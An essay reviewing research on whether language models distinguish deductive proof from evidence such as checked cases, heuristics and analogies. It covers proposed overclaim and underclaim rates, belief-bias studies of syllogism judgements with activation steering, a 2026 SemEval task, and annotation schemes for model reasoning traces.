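# Can language models keep evidence apart from proof in their own reasoning?

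## Proof, evidence and the words that mark them

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Given a mathematical problem, a current model usually writes two texts. The first is the reasoning trace, which may run to many pages, where the model tries approaches, tests small cases, makes mistakes and starts over. The second is the final answer for the reader, which includes a written-out proof if the problem asks for one. Developers train models for this work largely by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the last line matches a known answer, a lucky guess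 gets the same score as a proof.

Both texts mix proof with evidence. A model may deduce one line from the line above, try a formula on five cases and adopt it, estimate a sum by a rough argument, then cite a theorem from memory. Human mathematicians do the same. This becomes a problem when a reader can't tell which steps are proved and which rest on evidence, because the two fail in different ways. A deduction from true premises is wrong only if someone made a mistake in the reasoning, whereas a pattern can fail even when every calculation behind it was correct.

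### What a step can rest on

A step is deductive if its conclusion must be true when its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives an example: every even number above 2 is composite, 1058 is even and above 2, so 1058 is composite. The argument needs no symbols or formal language.

Taken literally, the definition admits arguments that nobody would accept as proofs. "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes" satisfies it, since a theorem is true whatever one writes in front of it. The encyclopedia describes a remedy from the philosopher Don Fallis, who counts as basic those inferences that mathematicians accept in a proof without further argument. A gap is then a place where the next claim does not follow by basic inferences from what the proof has already established. David Hilbert's definition of a proof is far stricter.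 As Stepan Nesterov (2026) restates it in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies this statement". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that form. Published proofs leave some steps to the reader, so whether a step counts as deductive depends a little on who is reading.

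Inductive checks test a general claim on particular cases, which supports the claim without proving it. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014 computers had confirmed this for every such number up to 4 × 10^18. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, 2026). Each confirmation is a valid deduction about one number, but the step from the tested numbers to all even numbers above 2 is not deductive.

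Goldbach's conjecture also has a heuristic behind it, a rough argument that usually leads to the right answer but does not guarantee it. About 25,000 pairs of odd numbers add up to 100,000. Roughly one odd number in six of that size is prime, so if primes fell at random, about one pair in 36, or some 700 pairs, would consist of two primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the true figure for numbers of this order as at least 500, and it tends to rise as the numbers grow. An even number with no such pair therefore looks extremely unlikely. But the argument does not prove the conjecture, because primes do not fall at random.

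An analogy suggests that a fact about one setting also holds in a similar one. The three medians of a triangle meet in a single point, so one might expect the four medians of a tetrahedron (the lines from each corner to the centre of the opposite face) to do the same, and they do. But the analogy fails for altitudes, which meet in a single point in a triangle but generally do not in a tetrahedron.

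The last case is the appeal to a known result, as in "x^7 + y^7 = z^7 has no solution in positive whole numbers, by Fermat's last theorem." If the theorem exists and its conditions hold, the conclusion follows by deduction, but the reader has only the writer's word for the theorem. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, an essay on how mathematicians work, William Thurston recalls learning as a graduate student which results he could quote without proof. He didn't need to have read the full papers, some accepted facts had no written source, and some published theorems were generally known to be false. He distrusted this system until he found that people could produce the proof when asked, or say who had it.

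A citation can also point to something that nobody has proved. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel studied a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, in which every even number above 2 need only be the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. 凤凰网 reports that he proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. His steps from assumption to conclusion were deductive, but if he had left out the assumption, the theorem would have claimed more than he had shown. In September 2026 a team using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the statement for all even numbers above 2 without the assumption.

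### Patterns that fail

Straight lines joining every pair of n points on a circle divide the disc into regions. The maximum number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. The number therefore doesn't always double when a point is added, as the first five values suggest it would.

It is easy to suspect a miscount, all the more because anyone who spaces the six points evenly will find only 30 (three of the lines then meet in the centre, and a small region disappears). A short deduction settles it. Draw the lines one at a time. A new line that crosses k earlier ones falls into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, so the line adds k + 1 regions. The final count is therefore 1 for the undivided disc, plus 1 for every line, plus 1 for every crossing. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, 2) lines, one for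 each pair of points. There are at most C(n, 4) crossings, because any four points form a quadrilateral and its two diagonals cross exactly once. So the maximum is

1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4),

which for n = 6 is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

The formula also explains why the pattern was so convincing. It equals the sum of the first five entries in row n − 1 of Pascal's triangle, counting the top row as row 0. Each whole row adds up to a power of two, twice the total of the row above. Up to five points, the row has no more than five entries, so the formula adds up the whole row and the count doubles with each new point. With six points, the formula leaves out the row's sixth entry, which is 1, so the count is one region short of doubling. (Ten points give 256, a power of two again, but doubling predicts 512.) Leo Moser used the puzzle in 1949 to warn against generalising from a few observations.

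Testing more than five cases would not have solved the problem. In 1919 George Pólya considered the statement that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He showed that it would imply the Riemann hypothesis, and it became known as Pólya's conjecture, though he never claimed it was true. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails somewhere, and estimated that the failure lay near 1.845 × 10^361. Two years later R. Sherman Lehman found a failure at 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the first is at 906,150,257. Someone testing each n in order would have seen more than 906 million successes before the first failure. Even in the stretch of failures that follows, the numbers with an even count of prime factors outnumber the rest by at most 829.

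Philosophers have asked whether checking cases supports a claim about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gottlob Frege's objection that numbers are poor ground for induction because, unlike places and times, they aren't uniform: a number's properties depend on its position in the series. The sample is also biased, since every number that anyone can test is tiny compared with nearly all the others. Alan Baker, who wrote the entry, accepts the bias but thinks it often works in the conjecture's favour. Small numbers tend to be the awkward boundary cases, so a conjecture that holds for them has passed its hardest tests. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, comes closest to failing at 4, 6 and 8, which can each be written as a sum of two primes in only one way. This seems a fair defence of checking cases as evidence, but it fits Pólya's conjecture badly, and nobody looking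 at the first 900 million cases could have known that the small numbers weren't the hardest tests.

Two projects reported in November 2026 illustrate the difference between checking many cases of a claim and proving it. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. On 13 November the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a project that had verified this for all zeros up to height 10^8, roughly 250 million of them, in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The resulting library had 240 million lines (66 million without comments and blanks) and took over 240,000 processor hours to build, but it did not settle whether the zeros above that height are also on the line. One week later the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released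 a proof of the whole hypothesis. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andreas Maier (2026) puts its length at 17 million lines of Lean, which makes it shorter than the library that covered only some of the zeros.

### Pólya on guessing, and a proposal to label the guesses

Pólya wrote two volumes on this sort of evidence. In his 1953 preface to the first, *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, he distinguishes demonstrative reasoning, which is "safe, beyond controversy, and final", from plausible reasoning, which is "hazardous, controversial, and provisional". Finished mathematics consists of demonstrative reasoning, but mathematicians need plausible reasoning to produce it, since they have to guess a theorem before proving it and guess the idea of the proof before working out the details. The main skill in demonstrative reasoning is telling a proof from a guess, and in plausible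 reasoning it is telling a more reasonable guess from a less reasonable one. Pólya wanted students to practise both, and expected each to become clearer as a result.

Probability theory shows how much a successful check supports a claim. If a claim A implies a testable consequence B, and B turns out to be true, the probability of A rises from P(A) to P(A)/P(B). Someone who gave the doubling rule a 50 per cent chance, and gave an overall chance of 60 per cent to counting 16 regions at five points, should raise their confidence in the rule to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent, after counting 16. The more surprising the consequence, the greater the rise. But the probability reaches 100 per cent only if B could not have happened without A, and showing this, once B is known to be true, would prove A.

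Forty years after Pólya wrote about how to guess well, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried about what happens when guesses enter the literature looking like theorems. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), they responded to physicists bringing a speculative style into geometry and topology by collecting cases from the history of mathematics in which such a style had done harm. One involved Jaffe himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. After two years with no sign of a proof, Jaffe and two colleagues resumed their own work on the problem and eventually proved the result twice. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. Jaffe and Quinn traced the harm in such cases to credit. Once someone has claimed a theorem, whoever does the hard work of proving it is seen as merely filling in details,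 so careful people stay away and the field stagnates. Readers also cannot tell which parts they can safely build on, and students copy the glamorous style without the skill behind it.

They proposed that speculative work use different words: "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". The title or abstract should also include a word such as "speculative", so that the warning would remain when other papers cited the work. They called this "truth in advertising" and insisted that they wanted more speculation, openly labelled.

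They used Thurston as an example, writing that his geometrization theorem, a deep result about three-dimensional spaces, rested on "beautiful but insufficient hints" and had blocked the field for others. He replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. The essay is now a classic defence of intuition, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget Thurston was defending the integrity of his own work. He wrote that he had a clear and complete flow of ideas which had withstood a great deal of scrutiny, and that the difficulty was communicating it. Some parts of the proof took him two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse. He objected to placing all mathematical work on one scale from speculation to rigour, because he thought mathematicians produce human understanding and proofs are one way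 of conveying it. He also said explicitly that he did not want weaker standards of proof.

In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn did not see how labeling speculation as speculation could suppress it. Most of the critics, they added, could judge a doubtful paper themselves or ask someone who could, but other readers depend on the written record.

They seem to be right on that last point, and the reader of a model's solution is usually in the position they describe, with a text and no one to ask. Thurston's observation about audiences also matters, because it implies that two competent readers may disagree about whether a step needs more argument. The labels that Jaffe and Quinn proposed would also be too coarse for a model's solution, because they apply to theorems and titles, while a model may go from deduction to guesswork and back within three lines.

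### Overclaims and underclaims

The 1993 proposal distinguishes a step's support from its mark, which are easy to confuse. The support is what the step rests on: deduction, checked cases, a heuristic, an analogy or an appeal to a known result. The mark is the wording the writer uses to tell the reader what kind of support the step has, such as "therefore", "this suggests" or "by Fermat's last theorem". In a proof, a bare assertion is also a mark, because readers take an unqualified line as proved. Support and mark can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

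| What the step rests on | The writer presents it as proved | The writer presents it as unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Accurate: "Any four points give one crossing, so there are at most C(n, 4) crossings." | Underclaim: the same argument, followed by "so there are probably at most C(n, 4) crossings." |
| Anything weaker | Overclaim: "The counts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so n points give 2^(n−1) regions." | Accurate: "The counts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 suggest 2^(n−1) regions, which remains to be proved." |

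An appeal to a known result is in the lower row. If the writer names a real theorem that applies, the mark is accurate, because the reader learns exactly what the step depends on and can look it up. Writing "it is well known that" before a claim nobody has proved is an overclaim.

Two rates measure how often the marks go wrong:

overclaim rate = non-deductive steps presented as proved ÷ all non-deductive steps

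underclaim rate = deductive steps presented as unproved ÷ all deductive steps

In an invented solution of 20 steps, 14 are deductive. Of the other six, three generalise from checked cases, one is a heuristic estimate, one is an analogy and one cites a theorem. The writer puts "therefore" before all three generalisations and the estimate, introduces the analogy with "one would expect", and names the theorem. One of the 14 deductions begins with "presumably". The overclaim rate is 4/6, or 67 per cent, and the underclaim rate is 1/14, or 7 per cent.

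A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. The writer marked 15 of the 20 steps correctly, or 75 per cent, but a writer who put "therefore" in front of every step would score 70 per cent on the same solution, with an overclaim rate of 100 per cent. A writer who hedged every step would have an overclaim rate of zero and an underclaim rate of 100 per cent. Neither writer's wording would help the reader see which steps were proved. Since a writer can bring either rate to zero by marking every step the same way, the two rates are informative only together.

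The rates also have weaknesses. With six non-deductive steps, changing one word can move the overclaim rate by 17 points, so a fair measurement has to pool many solutions. The rates also give an overclaim in a harmless side remark the same weight as one at the crux, where it means that there is no proof.

### Confidence is a separate matter

Researchers who study whether models know what they know often measure calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so that nine in ten of the claims it gives 90 per cent are true. Calibration is useful, but neither of the two rates measures it.

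Suppose a model tests 1,000 general claims on a great many cases each, gives every claim a probability of 99.9 per cent, and 999 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "we have proved" before each claim, its overclaim rate is 100 per cent, because it has only tested them. The rate would be the same even if all 1,000 were true. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by marking every unproved claim as unproved but giving each a probability of 50 per cent when nearly all are true.

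Mathematicians routinely distinguish evidence from proof. In 1922, Hardy and Littlewood wrote of Goldbach's conjecture that "there is no reasonable doubt that the theorem is correct" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but mathematicians still called it a conjecture a century later. A long proof can also deserve less confidence than a well-tested conjecture. If each of 200 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent.

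Researchers on mathematics teaching find the same confusion in students. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a paper on how students argue and prove, borrows a scheme from Raymond Duval in which a statement has an epistemic value for the person who makes it (obvious, possible, probable, absurd) and a separate logical value (true, false, undecidable). Duval also gives each statement a status, which is how it relates to the statements around it. Support is a matter of status, because neither the truth of a statement nor the writer's confidence in it determines what supports it. A tester who asks a model how sure it is of a step therefore learns only about the step's epistemic value, and has to examine what supports the step to find out whether the model has a proof.

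## Do models judge validity and plausibility by different standards?

A model can't reliably mark the difference between proof and evidence unless it can judge which of the two an argument provides. Psychologists test this ability in people by showing them short arguments and asking, for each one, whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, and whether the premises make the conclusion likely. They then rank the arguments by how often people answer yes to the first question, and again by how often they answer yes to the second.

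Suppose people have a single sense of how strong an argument is, and call an argument valid if its strength passes a high threshold and plausible if it passes a lower one. They will call more arguments plausible than valid, but the arguments they call valid more often will also be the ones they call plausible more often. If the two rankings differ, people are judging validity and plausibility by different standards, or on different information.

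This matters for marking because a well-tested conjecture can deserve more confidence than a long proof. A reasoner that judged validity and plausibility on a single scale would eventually call such a conjecture proved.

### People who answer both questions

In *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, Lance Rips (2001) had separate groups of people judge either the validity or the strength of the same arguments. In one valid argument, Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, and therefore she rolls in the mud. In an invalid one, Jill rolls in the mud, and therefore she rolls in the mud and gets dirty. People judging validity said yes more often to arguments like the first than to arguments like the second, while people judging strength did the reverse. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

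In *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, Heit and Rotello (2005) considered how people might judge validity and plausibility on a single scale but still give different answers. People asked what is likely may draw on their knowledge of the events described, while people asked what must be true may set it aside. To remove the influence of that knowledge, Heit and Rotello replaced the events with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, therefore Jill does D". Forty students judged whether the conclusion necessarily followed, and accepted 89 per cent of the valid arguments and 22 per cent of the invalid ones. Forty others judged whether the premises made the conclusion plausible, and accepted 93 and 55 per cent respectively.

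A second experiment used categories of animals and fruit, with 48 students in each group. The table gives the share of yes answers for each type of argument, with the bird version as the example.

| Argument | Judged valid | Judged strong |
|---|---|---|
| All birds have property C, so all robins do | 94% | 90% |
| All birds have property D, so all penguins do | 89% | 85% |
| All robins have property E, so all birds do | 25% | 60% |
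| All penguins have property F, so all birds do | 24% | 53% |

To compare the groups, Heit and Rotello used a statistic called d′, which measures how well someone separates valid from invalid arguments, however readily they say yes. It assumes that the felt strengths of the valid arguments form one bell curve and those of the invalid arguments another, and counts the standard deviations between the two peaks:

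d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Lowering the threshold raises both shares but leaves d′ alone. In the second experiment, people judging validity accepted 92 per cent of valid arguments and 24 per cent of invalid ones. If the other group had merely used a lower threshold, low enough to let in 57 per cent of the invalid arguments, it should have accepted about 99 per cent of the valid ones. It accepted 88 per cent. Averaged over individuals, d′ was 1.69 for validity and 0.78 for strength, which Heit and Rotello took as evidence against the single scale.

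They extended the work in 2010. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) summarises the results. Similarity between premise and conclusion affected judgements of strength more than judgements of validity, and logical validity affected judgements of validity more than judgements of strength. Time pressure made people who were judging validity less sensitive to validity and more sensitive to similarity. A model that used two kinds of information, roughly logical correctness and fit with what people associate, explained the data well, but a model that used only one did not. Hayes, Heit and Rotello thought it was too early to call the debate settled.

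Four years later, Brett Hayes argued for the opposing view. In *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018) tested a large set of models of reasoning against three collections of data. The only model the data did not rule out had a single scale of strength, with separate thresholds for validity and plausibility. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion from three more experiments in *The dimensionality of reasoning*.

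Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, explain how the earlier evidence could mislead. When a factor affects two tasks differently, this implies two processes only if the percentage of yes answers rises in a straight line with felt strength, and it can't, because percentages stop at 0 and 100. It is safer to assume only that greater strength never produces fewer yes answers. Under that assumption, refuting the single scale requires a reversal, where the two tasks put the arguments in different orders. The table above has no reversal, because the four types of argument come in the same order in both columns. Rips did find one, but the objection about background knowledge applies to his materials.

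*Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* reports Lassiter and Goodman's suggestion that the same probabilistic reasoning may produce both answers, and that the gap between them may come from the meanings of "necessary" and "plausible".

The number of processes seems less important to me here than it is to psychologists, since people have a stricter threshold for validity even on the single-scale account. I find it more worrying that people who had just read a definition of validity still accepted nearly a quarter of the invalid arguments.

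### Examples accepted as proof

In *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, Martin and Harel (1989) asked 101 trainee teachers to judge arguments for two statements, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For each statement, more than half accepted an argument from examples as a valid proof. More than 60 per cent accepted a correct deductive argument, and over a third accepted both kinds of argument.

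One of the statements was that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. *Mathematical Induction and Induction in Mathematics*, by Rips and Asmuth, reports the trainees' ratings of four arguments for it, counting only the top mark on a four-point scale as acceptance. The correct proof was accepted by 28 per cent of trainees, while 39 per cent accepted an argument that merely checked 12, 36 and 360, and 38 per cent accepted one that checked the more random-looking 49, 98 and 1176. Only 22 per cent accepted the fourth argument, which used 4, 8 and 24 but showed why the result held: 8 is 2 × 4 and 24 is 3 × 8, so 24 is (3 × 2) × 4. Replacing its numbers with letters gives the proof, yet the trainees preferred the examples that gave no reason.

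Undergraduates often offer examples instead of a proof even when they can use algebra. Rips and Asmuth describe a 2000 study by Eliaser in which undergraduates had to prove universal statements, such as that the square of an odd multiple of 5 is never divisible by 2. Only 41 per cent began with algebra, while 33 per cent offered several examples and 17 per cent offered one, although a later test showed that nearly all of them could use algebra. Other undergraduates, who only rated finished arguments, preferred an argument from several examples to the correct algebraic proof. Rips and Asmuth suspect that examples win because they are concrete and easy to follow, and deny that this shows that the mind blurs deduction and induction.

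In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) found that high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks, but preferred for themselves arguments that they found convincing and could check. Most of the proofs they wrote relied on examples, even though most of the students knew the limitations of doing so.

### Syllogisms that go against belief

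Tests of language models have mostly used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how three categories overlap. The right answer follows from logic, whereas testers need expert ratings to judge a critique of a philosophical argument. Testers can also write syllogisms whose validity conflicts with what the reader believes about the conclusion, as in two examples from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025).

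The argument "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats" is valid under the convention that each category has at least one member. Any canine would be a cat by the first premise and a dog by the second, so at least one dog would be a cat. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false.

The argument "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore, some dogs are canines" is invalid, even though every statement in it is true. If we replace "canines" with "birds", the premises are still true, but the conclusion that some dogs are birds is false. The premises only establish that dogs and canines are not cats, which doesn't show that any dogs are canines.

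People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this a content effect, or belief bias. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) compared early language models with people on three tasks. On simple judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, both were accurate and content made little difference. Both were less accurate on syllogisms, and did significantly better when the valid conclusions were believable and the invalid ones weren't. On the hardest task, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, models were generally more accurate than people, but content affected them more.

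Bertolazzi and colleagues repeated the syllogism test on ten newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 possible pairs of premise types. They measured the effect like this:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

A score of 0 means belief makes no difference, and 1 means belief decides every answer. Qwen2.5-32B, told to reply with just "valid" or "invalid", scored ½ × [(1.00 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348. The researchers also told each model to reason step by step before answering. The table shows four of the ten models, with the immediate-answer score before the arrow and the step-by-step score after it.

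| Model | Correct on valid, unbelievable | Correct on invalid, believable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% → 71% | 81% → 93% | 0.42 → 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61% → 93% | 68% → 87% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| Gemma3-27B | 75% → 99% | 82% → 94% | 0.18 → 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% → 87% | 86% → 98% | 0.06 → 0.06 |

Reasoning before answering removed most of the bias in nearly every model. Qwen3-32B was the exception, but it had little bias to begin with, and its drop from 90 to 87 per cent is a difference of two syllogisms.

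Even the models' immediate answers depended on logical form as well as belief. If they had depended on belief alone, the models would have called arguments concluding "some dogs are canines" valid more often than those concluding "some dogs are cats", whatever the premises. But Qwen2.5-7B, the most biased of the ten, called 29 per cent of the valid, unbelievable arguments valid, against 19 per cent of the invalid, believable ones, and the other nine models showed the same order with wider gaps. The models did apply a looser standard when the conclusion was believable. For Qwen2.5-32B, a believable conclusion raised acceptance of valid arguments from 61 to 100 per cent and of invalid ones from 2 to 33 per cent. Hayes, Heit and Rotello describe human belief bias in much the same way, as mainly a greater readiness to accept arguments with believable conclusions.

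### Where the two judgements overlap inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded these activations just before the model gave its answer. They averaged them over the syllogisms the model called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a vector that points from "invalid" to "valid" in the space of activations. They built a plausibility vector the same way from a separate task, in which the models saw the conclusions without any premises and judged whether they were true in the real world.

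Researchers can test whether such a vector affects the answer by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. This is called steering. It had almost no effect in the early layers. In some late layers, steering with the validity vector flipped nearly every judgment about validity, and steering with the plausibility vector flipped nearly every judgment about truth.

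The validity and plausibility vectors also pointed in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the paper examines most closely. Two control vectors, one for whether a request is harmful and one for which of two terms is the broader category, scored between −0.17 and 0.13 against the validity vector. Steering with the vector for one judgment could also change the other. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where the plausibility vector flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts on validity, or the validity vector flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts on truth. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the highest share flipped was about half.

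Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the vectors (estimated slope 0.557). To try to separate the two judgements, the researchers subtracted the average activations during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B, with accuracy almost unchanged, and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

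This is good evidence that the two judgements share machinery, but I am less sure that the model is confusing the two concepts. The measurements come from the last position before the answer, and the steering works in late layers, where the model may already be forming its answer. "Valid" and "true" both endorse something, and neither control asks the model to endorse a claim, so part of the overlap could be a general tendency to answer yes. Step-by-step reasoning also cut the content effect sharply without significantly changing the similarity of the vectors, so writing out the argument evidently lets a model work around whatever effect the overlap has on its immediate answers.

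Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. They did not test this. Mathematics might be a partial exception, because mathematicians often reason validly from a false assumption in proofs by contradiction.

### The 2026 shared task

In 2026 Marco Valentino and colleagues organised a public competition on the problem, Task 11 of the SemEval workshop. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid and pick out the premises that mattered, in English and then in several languages. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the size of the English validity set as 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability. The combined score was

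score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If accuracy and the content effect are both entered as percentages, even a small content effect lowers the score sharply. A system with 95 per cent accuracy and a content effect of one point would score 56, and one with 80 per cent accuracy and an effect of ten points would score under 24. Random guessing would score 50, because it would be 50 per cent accurate in every group and so show no content effect. A high rank therefore reflects low bias more than logical skill.

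Several entrants moved part of the logic out of the language model. The FregeLogic system combined a language model with formal verification, and *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that normalises the text and parses it by fixed rules. Others changed the training. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on syllogisms that a program had generated from logical rules, with a penalty whenever believability swayed the verdict. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that training small models on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation significantly lowered the bias, but the best of them scored only 27.80 per cent. Handing the verdict to a logic program provides little evidence about whether the language model can tell validity from believability unaided, though it may well be the sensible way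 to build a reliable system.

### From syllogisms to long solutions

A sceptic could accept these results but doubt that they matter for mathematics. A syllogism has only two premises, both visible, and the model is asked directly whether it is valid, whereas in a long solution a step's premises may be pages back and nobody asks whether the step is valid. The ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 can prove hard theorems, so I expect them to make very few mistakes on arguments as short as a syllogism.

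The bias could still matter in long solutions, because most of their intermediate claims are believable, and many are true. A gap in a proof therefore usually resembles the invalid syllogism about dogs and canines: the conclusion is believable, but the premises don't establish it. After reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 87 per cent of such syllogisms as invalid. If it did as well on a proof with five gaps, and its mistakes were independent, it would find all five only about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). The steps of a real proof are harder to judge than syllogisms, though a model may also spend much longer on them.

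I think a more serious limitation is that these syllogisms test for the wrong mistake. The premises about dogs, canines and cats offer practically no support for their conclusion, so a model that accepts the argument has relied on an outside belief instead of logic. Someone who calls a formula proved after checking a thousand cases makes a different error, which is to treat real evidence as proof. A model could be free of content effects and still make that error.

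Asking a model Rips's two questions about the same arguments, including some that rest on many checked cases, would test for it directly. Existing experiments each cover part of this. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models whether arguments were valid, but they asked about the plausibility of the conclusion alone, which measured what the models believed and not how much the premises supported the conclusion. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) did test how OpenAI's GPT-4 judges support. One question was whether "all mammals have property P" is better supported by dogs having the property or by hedgehogs having it. But GPT-4 only had to say which argument was stronger, which it could have done perfectly without any notion of proof.

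Passing the two-question test would also show only that a model can draw the distinction when asked. Nearly all of Eliaser's undergraduates could use algebra when tested on it, but half had offered examples as proof.

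## How models mark their steps, and where the marks are lost

To study how a model marks its steps, researchers have to split its reasoning trace into pieces and decide what each piece does.

### Labels for the working

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided reasoning traces into pieces of at most one sentence, labeled each piece by its role, and drew arrows from earlier pieces to the later ones that depend on them. They split a sentence if its halves had different roles, so "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a result followed by a plan. Five of the labels concern what a step is based on or how the model marks it.

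| Label | What it covers | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Knowledge from outside the problem, such as a theorem or a constant | "2^10 is 1024" |
| Reasoning | Anything the model derives from earlier pieces | "So, there are no real solutions to the inequality" |
| Assumption | A premise that the model marks as not necessarily true | "If it were 4" |
| Example | An instance of a more general idea | "Take n = 1" |
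| Reflection | An opinion about an earlier piece | "This seems off" |

The other labels are for plans, restatements and conclusions. There are 14 kinds of arrow. One runs from a premise to what follows from it, and three record whether a reflection is positive, uncertain or negative.

The annotation scheme has a separate label for appeals to known results, but it labels both deduction and induction as Reasoning. The annotation guide's examples of Reasoning include calculations and the sentence "It seems that the provided numbers are all prime numbers". The same kind of arrow leads from premises to a deduced conclusion and from 7² = 4 × 12 + 1 to the remark that all perfect squares seem to have the form 4n or 4n + 1. Lee and colleagues merged deduction and induction deliberately, because they expected the Example label on the premises to show which steps were inductions. But when an example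 runs over several sentences, only the first gets that label, and the calculations after it are labelled Reasoning. A generalisation from the last of those calculations then has the same labels as a deduction.

Four of the people who devised the scheme tried it on 31 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Two people labelled each trace independently, using the same division into pieces. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the roles and 0.92 for the arrows, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are high, but people who devised a scheme are likely to agree on it more than outsiders would. Most disagreements were about whether a piece was Reasoning or something else.

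Google's Gemini models then labelled 1,260 traces, split into about 248,000 pieces. Five models had written the traces on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. Reasoning was the most common label. Only 2.8 per cent of pieces were labelled Assumptions and 1.1 per cent Examples, an average of five or six assumptions and two examples per trace.

The Example label undercounts arguments from cases, because it misses the later sentences of each example and because the guide assigns a list of cases to Reasoning if it directly solves the problem. The Assumption label does not identify weak support either. About 42 per cent of the assumptions belonged to proofs by contradiction or to chains of alternative cases, where the model openly supposes something and may then validly deduce its conclusion.

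An older scheme comes from research on mathematics teaching. Alan Schoenfeld recorded students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems, and divided their work into episodes such as reading, planning and exploring. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this scheme to 38 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. Annotators labelled each of the 3,087 sentences as Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify or Monitor (for remarks such as "But wait, hold on").

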